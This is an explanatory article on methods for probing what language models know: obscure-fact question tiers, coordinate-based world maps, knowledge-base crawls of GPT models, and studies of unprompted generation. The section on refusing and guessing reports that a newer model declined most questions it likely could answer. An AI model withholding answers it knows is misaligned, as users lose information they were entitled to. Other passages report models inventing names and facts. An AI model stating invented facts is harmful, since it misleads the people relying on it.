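Li's results also show why dividing subjects into popular and obscure ones is too simple. The table compares questions asking for a name with questions asking for a founding or opening year, grouped by how many Wikipedia language editions cover the subject.

| Wikipedia editions covering the subject | Name questions answered correctly | Year questions answered correctly |
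|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 6–15 | 61.4% | 53.3% |
| 16 or more | 72.8% | 47.3% |

Thousands of texts name a famous bridge, but few mention the year it opened. Models also did better on the founding years of journals than on those of towns with similar coverage. Li suggests that a fact itself needs to appear often enough for models to learn it, however famous its subject is.

The results for computer scientists show a similar pattern. Citation counts and the h-index, another measure of academic influence, together explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised a researcher. After allowing for citations, models recognised 44.6% of researchers with unusual names but only 22.6% of those with common East Asian names. Researchers connected with widely used software seemed much more likely to be recognised, probably because tutorials and documentation repeat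 the name. Li examined this more closely for only 20 researchers, and three of the citation counts belonged to other people with the same name.

### Disputed size estimates

The first version of Li's paper attracted attention for its estimate that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Li, the paper's only author, works at Pine AI, a startup that makes an AI assistant. When Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis, they found two serious problems.

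One problem was in the scoring, which at that time deducted points for wrong answers. Small models guessed so often that some of their scores on the harder tiers were negative. Li's code raised these scores to zero, although the paper stated it did not. This narrowed the gap between small and large models, so a given lead in accuracy implied a much larger difference in estimated size.

The other problem was the questions, 131 of which Sturb and LawrenceC flagged as ambiguous or wrong. These included a quarter of the questions about researchers, many of whom share a name with somebody else in the field. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They regard the drop as evidence that the method is unreliable and do not offer the new figure as the true size.

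Li replied that an AI agent and the coding tool Claude Code had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review. Li also agreed that the method could not yet give reliable sizes for closed models. The results above come from the revised version, which drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 flawed questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

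An interval of roughly threefold either way corresponds to only about 8 points of accuracy, so modest differences in how models respond can badly distort an estimate. The calibration is also weakest for the largest models, because only two of its data points are above a trillion parameters.

Wrong answer keys cause a different kind of error. While checking the Wikidata questions, Li found several mistakes in the database, such as the wrong founding year for a medical college. After Li corrected them, the affected questions moved from tier 7 to tier 5, because some models had answered correctly and been marked wrong.

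### Refusing and guessing

Li's revised scoring gives no credit for a refusal or a wrong answer. The highest scores among models tested by mid-2026 were 83.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro, 82.6% for GPT-5.5 and 80.5% for Claude Fable 5. Li left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because its answers define tier 6. The best models answered only about 22–28% of tier 7 correctly, and Li suspects that some of those answers were lucky guesses.

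A low score may reflect refusals to answer more than missing knowledge. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On tier 5, refusals rose from 15% of the questions to 85%. Under Li's formula, the drop in accuracy would imply that Sonnet 4 is more than twenty times smaller than its predecessor. Sonnet 4 probably retained many of the facts it declined to state, but Li acknowledges that the answers alone cannot prove this.

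Models differ greatly in how often they guess. On the three hardest tiers, when GPT-4.1 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer rather than "I don't know" 98–99% of the time. The figure was 3–4% for the small versions of GPT-5 and averaged 11% for Claude models. The share of wrong answers also varied with the kind of question, from under 1% for capitals to 37–47% for years, perhaps because any four-digit number looks like a plausible year.

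Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied what models predict when the text before a token gives them little to go on. They found that models lean towards tokens that are common in the training corpus. A model produces its probabilities by multiplying its final activations by a table of weights with one row for each token. One direction in the space of those activations corresponds closely to how often each token occurs in ordinary text. The researchers could therefore split each prediction into a part based on frequency and a part based on context:

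$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{frequency}}(w)^{\lambda} \times L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

The exponent λ measures how much the model relies on frequency. Suppose one token is 100 times as common as another. Frequency alone makes the common token 100 times as likely if λ is 1, 10 times as likely if λ is 0.5, and no more likely if λ is 0.

In Llama models, λ was high at the start of a passage and fell as the text continued. When Liu and colleagues switched to an unrelated passage partway through, λ jumped and then fell again. It stayed high when they shuffled the tokens, so the drop came from coherent information rather than the amount of text.

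These experiments used running text rather than quiz questions, and the most common tokens are commas and words like "the". A question about a founding year already calls for a year, so token frequency can explain at most part of the model's choice. Li's data are also evidence against the idea that all models fall back on the same common answer. When two models from different companies both got a rare fact wrong, they hardly ever gave the same wrong answer, while closely related models did so in 30–55% of cases.

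### Asking about every point on a map

A researcher can avoid choosing individual facts by asking the same question about every point on a grid. In *How Does a Blind Model See the Earth?* (2025), a user of the forum LessWrong gave models a latitude and longitude and told them to answer only "Land" or "Water". Most of the maps used points two degrees apart, which means about 16,000 questions for each model. Where possible, the author read the probabilities of the two words and calculated

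$$P(\text{land}) = \frac{p(\text{"Land"})}{p(\text{"Land"}) + p(\text{"Water"})}$$

If a model gives "Land" a probability of 0.6 and "Water" 0.2, the point gets a value of 0.75. Plotting these values as shades produces a map of the world according to the model. When a model's probabilities were not available, the author usually asked each question four times and counted the answers. The whole project cost about $100.

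The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, labelled the whole planet as land. The 7-billion-parameter version produced separate smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and larger versions produced recognisable continents. If the models had only memorised the coordinates of cities, the author would have expected spots of land around population centres. The smooth shapes suggest that the models fill in the areas between places mentioned in their training data, so a model can be right about a point in Siberia without having stored anything about it.

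Factors other than size also affected the maps. A version of Qwen 2.5 further trained on computer code produced a much worse map than the ordinary version. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, did worse than the older Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Scout also did badly on Li's questions, where its score suggested only 18 billion parameters. Li attributes that score to refusals, but Scout's poor map makes this explanation less convincing, because the map task only required the model to choose between two words.

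The maps may understate what models know about geography. One reader pointed out that a person who can draw the world from memory might have trouble with coordinates, though another thought such a person could lay a grid over the remembered map and look up the answer. A third had asked GPT-4 to draw countries in code and thought the results showed more detailed knowledge than the maps did.

A picture makes it easy to notice some errors that would be lost in an average score. For example, many models' maps showed New Zealand clearly but attached Madagascar to Africa. But the approach requires a complete list of points to ask about, and no such list exists for people, books or companies. It also works best when neighbouring points have similar labels. One reader gave GPT-5 a location in what3words, a system that identifies each small square of the Earth by three unrelated words. Even with web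 search, the model's answer was that an address in central London was probably in the sea.

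## Crawling a model's knowledge from one entity to the next

A knowledge crawl finds new entities to ask about in the model's earlier answers, so it needs no ready-made list of people, books or companies. It produces a collection of triples that researchers can search and count like records in a database.

### The steps of a crawl

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) tried the idea on GPT-3 in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*. For an entity such as Alan Turing, their program first prompted the model for relations that applied to him, such as "place of birth" and "educated at". The program then prompted it for the objects of each relation, such as King's College and Sherborne School for "educated at".

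The researchers wanted as few false triples as possible, so they collected questions that GPT-3 got wrong. For example, if GPT-3 named the basketball player Klay Thompson as a child of Bill Clinton, they could add that question to the prompt with "Don't know" as the answer. They also had GPT-3 reword each relation, and kept only objects that at least two wordings produced. They ran the program on 140 starting entities, going at most two steps from each, and 82–92% of the triples were correct. They could not calculate what share of GPT-3's knowledge these triples covered, because nobody knows the total.

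Asking about every relation separately takes too many requests for a large crawl. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, replaced these requests with a single one per entity. Their crawler, GPTKB, repeats four steps:

1. Take an entity from a queue, which at first contains only the seed, the entity where the crawl starts.
2. Ask the model for all the facts it knows about that entity, as triples.
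3. Ask the model which objects in those triples are named entities, such as people, organisations and works of art, rather than dates, numbers or phrases.
4. Add any new entities to the queue and return to step 1.

The third step keeps the crawl on track. Without a good filter, early versions wandered off into translations and other linguistic material.

The crawl moves outwards in layers. Let M(s) be the triples the model returns for an entity s, and let layer E₀ contain only the seed. Each new layer contains the named entities that first appear in answers about the previous one:

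$$E_{d+1}=\{\,o \text{ a named entity}:\ (s,p,o)\in M(s)\text{ for some } s\in E_d\,\}\ \setminus\ (E_0\cup\dots\cup E_d)$$

The crawl ends if a layer is empty. Hu and colleagues started from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who described a system of linked documents in 1945. The crawl reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three.

The raw triples then need consolidation, because the model uses many names for the same relation, such as "instanceOf" and "isA". The program goes through the relations from the most to the least common, and compares each with the more common ones. It merges a relation r into the one whose name is closest in meaning if their similarity exceeds a threshold:

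$$t(r)=1.4\times\frac{\log f(r)}{\log f_{\max}},\qquad \text{kept between } 0.75 \text{ and } 0.95$$

Here f(r) is the number of triples that use r, and f_max is that number for the most common relation, about three million. A relation with fewer than about 3,000 triples therefore needs a similarity of 0.75, while one with more than about 25,000 needs 0.95. This step reduced 788,000 relation names to 567,000.

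Consolidation can also add errors that the model did not make. In a later crawl, Ghosh and colleagues found "founder" and "author" listed as relations that hold in both directions, as marriage does, because the program had merged them with the wrong relations.

### Three large crawls

The first GPTKB used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models available in mid-2025. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, used GPT-5.1 to generate the facts and GPT-5-mini to recognise and match names. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes how version 2.0 works. All three crawls started from Vannevar Bush.

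| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Running time | 27 hours | 18 days | 70 days |
| Cost of model use | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Triples that software judged true | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |

Version 2.0 is smaller because the researchers stopped it after querying about a million entities, not because GPT-5.1 knows less.

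The last row makes the improvement in accuracy look larger than it was. For the first GPTKB, a language model compared each triple with five search results. It found direct support for 31% and rated another 61% plausible. Accuracy did vary with the choice of model. In smaller crawls, all of similar size, web evidence confirmed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's triples, 69% of those from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and 78% of GPT-4o's.

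For version 2.0, however, the judge could choose its own searches and also saw GPT-5.1's description of the subject. The description helps the judge tell which of several people called John Martin a triple is about, but it may also bias the judge towards the model's own account. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share judged true fell from 92.8% to 80% without the description. The 80% figure is the fairer comparison with the 75.5% for GPT-4.1.

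The share judged false fell even more, from 19.5% in version 1.5 to 0.5% in version 2.0, but much of this drop may also be due to the judge. When the researchers compared three judges without showing them descriptions, Llama 4 Scout, which used fixed search queries, labeled 19.9% of triples false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write their own queries, labeled less than 2% false.

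### The city and the film called Munich

The first two versions identified entities by name. They would treat (Europe, hasMajorCity, Munich) and (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich) as statements about the same thing, although the second refers to *Munich*, a 2005 film in which Amalric acted. When such a crawler prompts the model for facts about "Munich", it is likely to get facts about the city and none about the film. Identifying entities by name can also split one entity into several, as in version 1.5, which lists "New York City", "New York City, USA" and "N.Y.C." separately.

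Version 2.0 gives every entity an identification number, a label, a one-sentence description and a list of other names. Suppose it already has an entry for the city when the triple about Amalric comes up. It then works as follows:

1. The program finds the five entities with the most similar names and shows them to GPT-5-mini, along with their descriptions and the triple. GPT-5-mini can choose one of them, "none of the above" or "unsure". The capital of Bavaria is not an actor's notable work, so the right answer is "none of the above".
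2. GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity, based on the triple: "A 2005 historical drama thriller film".
3. The program finds the closest descriptions among entities with exactly the same name and has GPT-5-mini check again for a match. This catches names with many owners, such as the 309 university departments called "Faculty of Law", which a list of five candidates could not cover.
4. If there is still no match, the film gets its own number. When the program later asks for facts about it, the prompt includes the description, so GPT-5.1 can tell that the question is about the film.

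The program takes new names one mention at a time. If it handled "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same moment, neither would be among the candidates for the other, and it could create two entities for the city. It handles many mentions of a name together only after that name has come up more than 50 times. Processing new names one at a time partly explains why the crawl took 70 days.

The researchers checked 100 examples of each kind of decision by hand:

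| What the program had done | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merged two mentions with the same name | 98% |
| Merged two mentions with different names | 91% |
| Kept apart two entities with the same name | 100% |
| Left an entity without a duplicate under another name | 95% |

One wrong merge combined Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a duke of Urbino, with an empress of the same name who lived a century later. The figure in the last row may be slightly too high, because the researchers looked for duplicates only among the 20 most similar names. The second comparison, in step 3, is worth doing, because in a smaller crawl without it, 22% of the entities checked in one sample had duplicates.

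The program reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities and separated about 132,000 entities that shared their names with others. The same data listed 365 members of the eurozone when names served as identifiers and 30 after disambiguation, still more than the actual 21.

The count of 6.1 million entities in version 1.5 is therefore too high. Ghosh and colleagues estimated that at least 2% were duplicates, but they counted only duplicates that the model had listed as aliases. The reduction in version 2.0 suggests that the true share is much higher.

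### What GPT-4.1 stated

A manual check of 100 triples from version 1.5 found 75% correct, almost the same as the software's figure. Ghosh and colleagues contrast this with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, but the two figures aren't comparable. People chose the questions on MMLU, and because it is multiple-choice, guessing alone gets about a quarter of them right. In a crawl, the model has to produce the statement itself, often about something as obscure as a village or an album. The checkers also counted a triple as correct only if they could confirm it, and some triples made too little sense to check.

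Distance from the seed is a rough measure of obscurity, because a crawl tends to reach well-known things first. Ghosh and colleagues checked 100 triples from each layer of version 1.5. Entities in later layers were less likely to appear in Wikidata, but the triples were about as accurate as those in earlier layers. At that sample size, each estimate has a margin of error of more than eight percentage points, so the check could have missed a moderate decline in accuracy.

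This seems to contradict the question tests, in which models did worse on obscure subjects. One explanation is that a crawl doesn't specify which facts the model must give. If a model has learned three facts about a minor poet, it can give those three, while a fixed test might require a fourth. GPT-4o-mini did get worse with distance from the starting entity. Web searches could confirm that about 70% of its entities existed by the tenth layer, compared with 74% overall. The characters it had invented included "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI", as well as "Agent 71" and "Agent 72", which it produced by counting upwards.

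When GPT-4.1 was wrong, it usually gave a real subject the wrong object. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples that they could not verify. In 32, the object was wrong. For example, GPT-4.1 listed William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. Nine others had a problem with the subject, and the remaining nine had a strange relation, probably from a bad merge.

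The crawl has a different mix of content from Wikidata, where 38% of entries are scholarly articles, 10% are people and 7% are stars and other astronomical objects. People are by far the largest group in the crawl, with about 1.2 million of the 6.1 million entities, or a fifth, followed by films, companies, books and songs. (Ghosh and colleagues give 41%, which would fit a total of 2.9 million.) The crawl also has many statements about what makes something notable, including 1.5 million that list a notable work.

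Americans account for 31.5% of the stated nationalities but 4.3% of the world's population. Indians account for 3.6% of the nationalities and 18.2% of the population, and Chinese people for about 1% and 17.6%. The skew probably reflects English-language training text, but the crawl's English prompts may add to it. Version 2.0, which also used English prompts, shows a similar imbalance, with 86,000 entries for the United States and 1,000 for China.

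The content in other languages forms separate clusters. Ghosh and colleagues followed chains of triples that led from an English entity to one in another language, and only 22.6% of these chains returned to an English statement. For Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew entities, the figure was below 10%. They conclude that the model organises much of its non-English knowledge by language. However, the model may answer in the language of the name in the prompt, which would produce the same clusters even if it stored facts from all languages together. Version 2.0 cannot settle this because its filter accepts only English names in Latin script.

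Some findings would be hard to anticipate when writing a list of questions. Among 2.7 million triples with dates, the years 1753 and 1758 appear unusually often. Most of the triples with those years record when somebody described a plant or animal, and they coincide with Carl Linnaeus's publication of the two works that founded modern biological naming. Dates also show roughly when the training data ends. The number of recorded deaths falls steeply towards June 2024, the end date that OpenAI reports for GPT-4.1.

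### Why the gender counts disagree

The three crawls give conflicting counts of how often the model states that somebody is female or male:

| Crawl | Female | Male |
|---|---|---|
| GPTKB (GPT-4o-mini) | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| GPTKB v1.5 (GPT-4.1) | 196,000 | 168,000 |
| GPTKB 2.0 (GPT-5.1) | 34,000 | 70,000 |

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the female majority in version 1.5 to the developer deliberately correcting gender bias. But the counts include only entities whose gender the model stated, which was about 22% of people in version 1.5. In the first GPTKB, 47% of first names were male and 37% female, even though far more of the stated genders were female than male. GPT-4o-mini therefore seems to have listed more men but mentioned gender more often for women. The same could be true of GPT-4.1.

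The labels that remain after consolidation also affect the result. In version 1.5, women outnumber men by 31% in the class "person", but men outnumber women in the separate class "human".

Both the model and the method changed between versions 1.5 and 2.0. The new prompt includes a description of the subject and suggests 25 to 50 facts for popular subjects instead of 50 to 100. The crawl also covers far fewer entities. If GPT-5.1 mentions gender for a larger share of people than the earlier model did, a male majority could appear even if both models know about the same men and women. Hu and colleagues present the new counts as evidence of a clear gender bias but do not report how many people have a stated gender. A fair comparison would require running both models through the same crawler, then asking them about the gender of every person found.

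### Whether a crawl ends and gives the same result twice

None of the large crawls ran out of new entities, so they could not show whether a crawl ever finishes. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested this on three narrow topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 index of German companies. The model was prompted to return nothing for entities outside the topic. With GPT-4.1-mini, all 30 standard runs (ten per topic) ended on their own within about three hours. An average run on Babylon found 1,670 entities.

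Other settings were less reliable. When the researchers wrote the Babylon prompts in ten languages, the runs in Italian, German and French were still running after 96 hours. The Italian run kept producing longer versions of the same entity, such as "government of Elam" and then "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Of five other models, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 stopped on their own, but Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and Teuken did not. Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 entities when the researchers stopped it, including the Central Bank of Iraq, founded in 1947. Teuken kept adding the same syllable to a name, and each repetition counted as a new entity.

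A crawl ends when the model starts returning empty lists, but that does not prove the collected list is complete. If a crawl never ends, the model may be generating nonsense rather than drawing on a huge store of knowledge. The Babylon runs typically took about 20 layers to finish, while GPTKB and its version 1.5 stopped after ten. That early stop alone probably left many topics in the large crawls incomplete.

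To compare two runs, Giordano and Razniewski divided the number of entity names in both by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The average Jaccard similarity (J) between runs was 0.33 for Babylon, 0.41 for the television series and 0.51 for the stock index, even with the model's temperature set to zero. For two runs of equal size, about 50%, 58% and 68% of the names in one would also appear in the other, based on the formula 2J/(1+J).

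The researchers conclude that the knowledge is consistent but the model words it differently each time. Their own figures only partly support this. When they also counted names with nearly the same meaning, the shares rose only to 58%, 61% and 69%, though that test was strict and may have missed some rewordings. They also examined 20 Babylon entities that one run found and another seemed to miss. Five were in the second run under a slightly different name, and in two cases the model had not classified the phrase as a named entity. The other 13 were missing because the second run never reached the entity that led to them or did not state the connecting fact.

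Whole triples varied more. The ten Babylon runs produced 53,320 different triples, although an average run contained only 11,700. About 61% of the triples appeared in one run, and 2% appeared in all ten. Triples counted as the same only if their wording was identical, so these figures understate how much the runs agreed in content.

Changing the seed entity made almost no difference. Ten runs that started from different Babylonian people, objects and ideas agreed with one another about as well as ten runs that all started from King Hammurabi. Raising the randomness setting also had little effect. The language of the run mattered most. After translation into English, only 28% of the names from one language's run had a close match in another's.

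Combining runs makes the result more stable. When Giordano and Razniewski kept only entities found in all three runs of a group, the share with a close match in another group rose from 58% to 75%. But this also removes obscure material. The overlap between runs was 0.51 for the best-known quarter of Babylonian entities and only 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata, the entities a crawl is most useful for finding.

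### What a crawl leaves out

A crawl can find an entity only if an answer about something else mentions it. A model may state that a minor painter was born in Munich but not mention her when it describes the city, so the crawl will miss her unless another answer names her. The reversal curse makes such omissions more likely. Version 1.5 contains about 402,000 statements that one person is married to another, and only 16% of them have a matching statement in the opposite direction.

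Models' answers are far from complete even for entities that a crawl reaches. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) gave 20 models the GPTKB prompt for 500 subjects with Wikipedia articles. They compared each answer with the subject's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web pages. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these texts support, and recall is the share of facts in the texts that the model stated.

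| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3% | 34.9% |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall of the 20 models. Measured recall may be too low, since asking for everything about a subject is unlikely to bring out every detail, and the models may hold many facts they did not state. Measured precision may also be too low, because 20 pages leave out much of what is on the web about a subject. Telling models to follow a standard format made their statements more accurate but reduced the number of facts they covered, so how much knowledge a crawl finds depends partly on its format.

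The prompt tells the model to return an empty list if the subject is not a named entity, so the crawl covers the Space Needle but not rust, grief or how to bake bread. In a sample from version 1.5, 60% of entities fell under the humanities and 24% under the arts, but only 0.2% under science. That share understates how much science GPT-4.1 has absorbed, because much of it concerns processes and general laws rather than things with proper names.

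Skills are missing too, as they would be from any list of triples. Triples are also poorly suited to facts that involve more than two things. To state that Chemnitz is 75 kilometres from Dresden, GPT-5.1 had to create a relation called "distanceToDresden".

Contested views lose their context in the triple format, which has no place for who holds an opinion, how certain it is or what the other side thinks. "Notable for" looks like the same kind of statement as "born in", although people can disagree about the first. If the simulator view is right, this is a serious gap, because the crawl records only what the Assistant states. GPTKB 2.0 can show which answer first led to an entity, but it doesn't link facts to the training documents behind them.

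### Belief or invention

Cohen and colleagues count any statement a model makes as a belief, and any true belief as knowledge. By that definition, every triple in a crawl is a belief, including one that names a spouse the model has just made up. In the stricter sense, a belief is a claim the model makes with some consistency, so identifying one requires asking more than once.

The prompt affects how many facts a model outputs. The first GPTKB prompt suggested "5 or 10" facts for less popular subjects and "50 to 100 or more" for very popular ones. The results clustered around these numbers, with 860,000 entities having 10 triples and 66,000 having 50. A model that has seven facts about a village may therefore add three more to reach ten.

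Ghosh and colleagues found more direct evidence of invention when they asked GPT-4.1 for the missing partner in 100 marriages that version 1.5 recorded in only one direction. The model gave the right name in 9% of cases, gave no name in 13%, and made one up in the rest. Asking for someone's spouse can thus produce a name even when the model cannot recall one. Most triples in a crawl, however, come from open requests, which let the model leave out the spouse. That may be why the crawl as a whole is much more accurate than these answers.

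Repeating a request helps to separate beliefs from inventions. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about Vannevar Bush 100 times. The largest group of similar answers contained 52 runs, which averaged 21 triples each but produced only 79 different triples in total. If the model had invented everything each time, there would have been many more. A triple that appears in most runs is a reasonable candidate for a belief, while one that appears once could be an invention, a rewording or an obscure fact that the model rarely recalls. However, consistency does not prove belief, because the same prompt could lead to the same invention every time.

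No one has repeated a crawl of millions of entities in this way, but duplicate entities in the early crawls caused some questions to be repeated by accident. The first GPTKB crawl queried the model about the river Elbe under at least five names, including "River Elbe" and "The Elbe River". Three of the answers gave its length as 1,094 kilometres and two as 1,091. Version 2.0 tries to merge such names before querying, so it makes fewer requests but no longer reveals when the answers disagree.

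## Letting the model write freely and studying what comes out

A knowledge crawl still needs a starting entity and a request for facts. Researchers can instead give the model almost no prompt, let it write, and repeat this thousands of times. They don't choose the topic, and the output can include stories, computer code and worked problems, which a list of triples leaves out.

Models write by sampling. Software picks the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Two common settings change these probabilities. A temperature T replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T), so a temperature of 1 changes nothing and a lower one favours likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability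 of 70%, "Portland" 22% and "Tacoma" 8%. A top-p of 0.9 removes Tacoma and raises Seattle to 76%. A temperature of 0.5 would instead raise Seattle to 90%.

### Openings that name no topic

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, wrote 36 short openings in six styles. The openings include "Actually,", "Let's break this down.", "Shall we explore something?", "This article presents" and a lone question mark. They ran each of 16 post-trained models with public weights 16,000 times, starting each run from a randomly chosen opening. This produced 256,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

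The researchers left out the chat template, the markers that normally show a model where a user's message begins and ends. With the template, models often responded to an opening by asking what the user wanted to discuss. The template also reduced variety in a separate test, in which 14 models wrote metaphors about time. Most answers with the template compared time to a river or a weaver, but without it the models also used mirrors, architects, currency and shadows.

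One of the 16 models, the larger version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, labelled every text with a category and a subcategory. Another model converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, so that the researchers could plot the texts on a map. To check the labels, they had Claude and Gemini models label about 33,000 of the texts again. All three labellers chose the same category for only 63% of these texts, but many disagreements were between neighbouring fields such as computer science and mathematics, and the most common categories hardly changed.

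### What each family of models wrote about

The texts covered 123 categories with at least 50 examples each, from law and cooking to archaeology, but the mix differed between model families. GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1% of their texts and mathematics in 24.6%. The two subjects together made up 22.7% of the texts from Alibaba's Qwen models and 19.9% of those from DeepSeek. Meta's Llama models wrote about them least, and their most common category was literature (9.1%), followed by psychology and philosophy. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect this is because its training data contains a lot of exam material.

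| Family tested by Kwon and Zou | Texts about religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert | Repetitive texts with phrases such as "let me know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Under 0.05% | 68.2% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek | 4.6% | 56.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen | 2.6% | 35.7% | 27.8% |
| Llama | 1.9% | 27.6% | 14.6% |

Religious texts make up less than 5% of DeepSeek's output, so they stand out only by comparison. A Claude model rated the difficulty, and the differences were smaller when a Gemini model did the rating.

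Models of different sizes within a family usually wrote about similar topics. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of topics, the GPT-OSS models with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters scored 0.94. The two DeepSeek models resembled each other less, but overall the mix seems to depend more on how a developer trains its models than on their size.

The last column of the table covers repetitive texts. Kwon and Zou counted a text as repetitive if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared five or more times in a row and filled at least 5% of the text. This happened in 6.8% of all texts, from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, and the repetition nearly always continued to the length limit. The researchers cut the repetitive passages before labelling the texts and studied those passages separately.

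GPT-OSS mostly repeated formatting marks. Llama sometimes repeated links to personal social media accounts. Most of the links were invalid, but one text contained Facebook and Instagram links that still worked in January 2026. A DeepSeek text repeated a mathematics problem and its solution, with the two speakers labelled "human" and "gpt". Nobody can tell from the output whether DeepSeek reproduced a training document or made up a plausible one. Polite closing phrases in the output suggest that habits from post-training persist even without the chat template, though the models could also have picked them up from chatbot conversations posted on the web.

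### Writing about a subject and being good at it

GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, a smaller share than any other model family, yet Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse on tests of legal knowledge. They conclude that what a model writes about unasked does not reliably predict what it can do. They report no legal test scores, so the example only illustrates this conclusion. But the reasoning is sound, because a legal question makes legal text likely even from a model that rarely produces it unasked. A model may therefore have absorbed a topic thoroughly even if that topic is missing from its free samples.

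It is also risky to infer that a model knows a subject well because it writes a lot about it. A model can write pages of mathematics that is elementary or wrong. The researchers rated how advanced the texts were, but not whether they were correct.

Even a topic-neutral opening makes some subjects more likely than others. Openings such as "Let's think step by step." led mostly to mathematics and programming, while those that sounded like a research article, such as "Evidence indicates that", led to more medicine and biology. Kwon and Zou randomly split the openings into two halves, each with three from every style, and both halves gave nearly the same mix of subjects. The results therefore don't depend on individual phrases, but a different set of styles could have produced a different ranking.

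Mathematics and programming were among the top five categories for every model family that wrote freely, whereas science made up only 0.2% of entities in a sample from the knowledge crawl of GPT-4.1. Differences in both the models and the prompts could contribute to this contrast. Crawl prompts request things with proper names, while a free-writing prompt such as "Let's reason about this carefully." often comes before a worked solution.

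### How close unprompted text stays to the corpus

The developers of these 16 models have not released their full training data, so nobody can check how closely the samples follow it. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose training data is public. It covers versions with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

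A search for matching words would treat a paraphrase as new, so the researchers compared embeddings instead. Let y be a generated text, C the corpus and e(·) the function that turns a text into an embedding. The novelty of y is its distance from the closest passage d in the corpus:

$$\text{novelty}(y)=\min_{d\in C}\left(1-\cos(e(y),e(d))\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a text with an exact equivalent in the corpus has a novelty of 0. A fast search finds the 100 passages most similar to a text, and a more precise program compares them with 50- to 500-token pieces of the text. The researchers then divide the similarity by the typical value for human-written Reddit posts and scientific papers that are not in the corpus. A score above 1 means the model's text is closer to the corpus than new human writing is.

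The base models started from an empty prompt, and the instruction-tuned ones received a neutral request such as "Generate a text". Both produced text closer to the corpus than when they continued a 1,000-token human-written passage. Davydov and colleagues explain that unprompted writing draws more directly on what the model learned to predict, while a prompt narrows the subject. Longer unprompted texts were generally less similar to the corpus than short ones, so the models were not simply reproducing whole documents.

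However, the score measures only the distance to the nearest passage in the corpus, so a text can score as close without being representative. A model that wrote the same cookie notice every time would score as very close, but we would learn nothing about the rest of the corpus from its output. Some of the gap between prompted and unprompted text may also come from the subjects of the prompts, which the researchers took from documents outside the training data.

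On sets of questions, instruction-tuned models usually gave answers less similar to the corpus than base models did, even when Davydov and colleagues counted only correct answers. But some of the novel answers they counted may be mistakes. In one of their examples, the larger instruction-tuned SmolLM2 model was asked what happens if you swallow gum, and it warned that gum could block the digestive system. The grading counted this as correct, although the reference answer says that gum passes through.

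### How post-training narrows the choice of topic

Post-training can reduce the range of subjects a model's answers cover, even if it moves those answers away from the corpus. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested this with eight open requests, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They sampled 50 answers to each request from a base model and its post-trained version, at a temperature of 1. For all eight requests, the post-trained model repeated its most common topic more often than the base model did and named fewer different topics. A researcher listing foods from such answers would need many more samples from the post-trained model to find as many as the base model gives.

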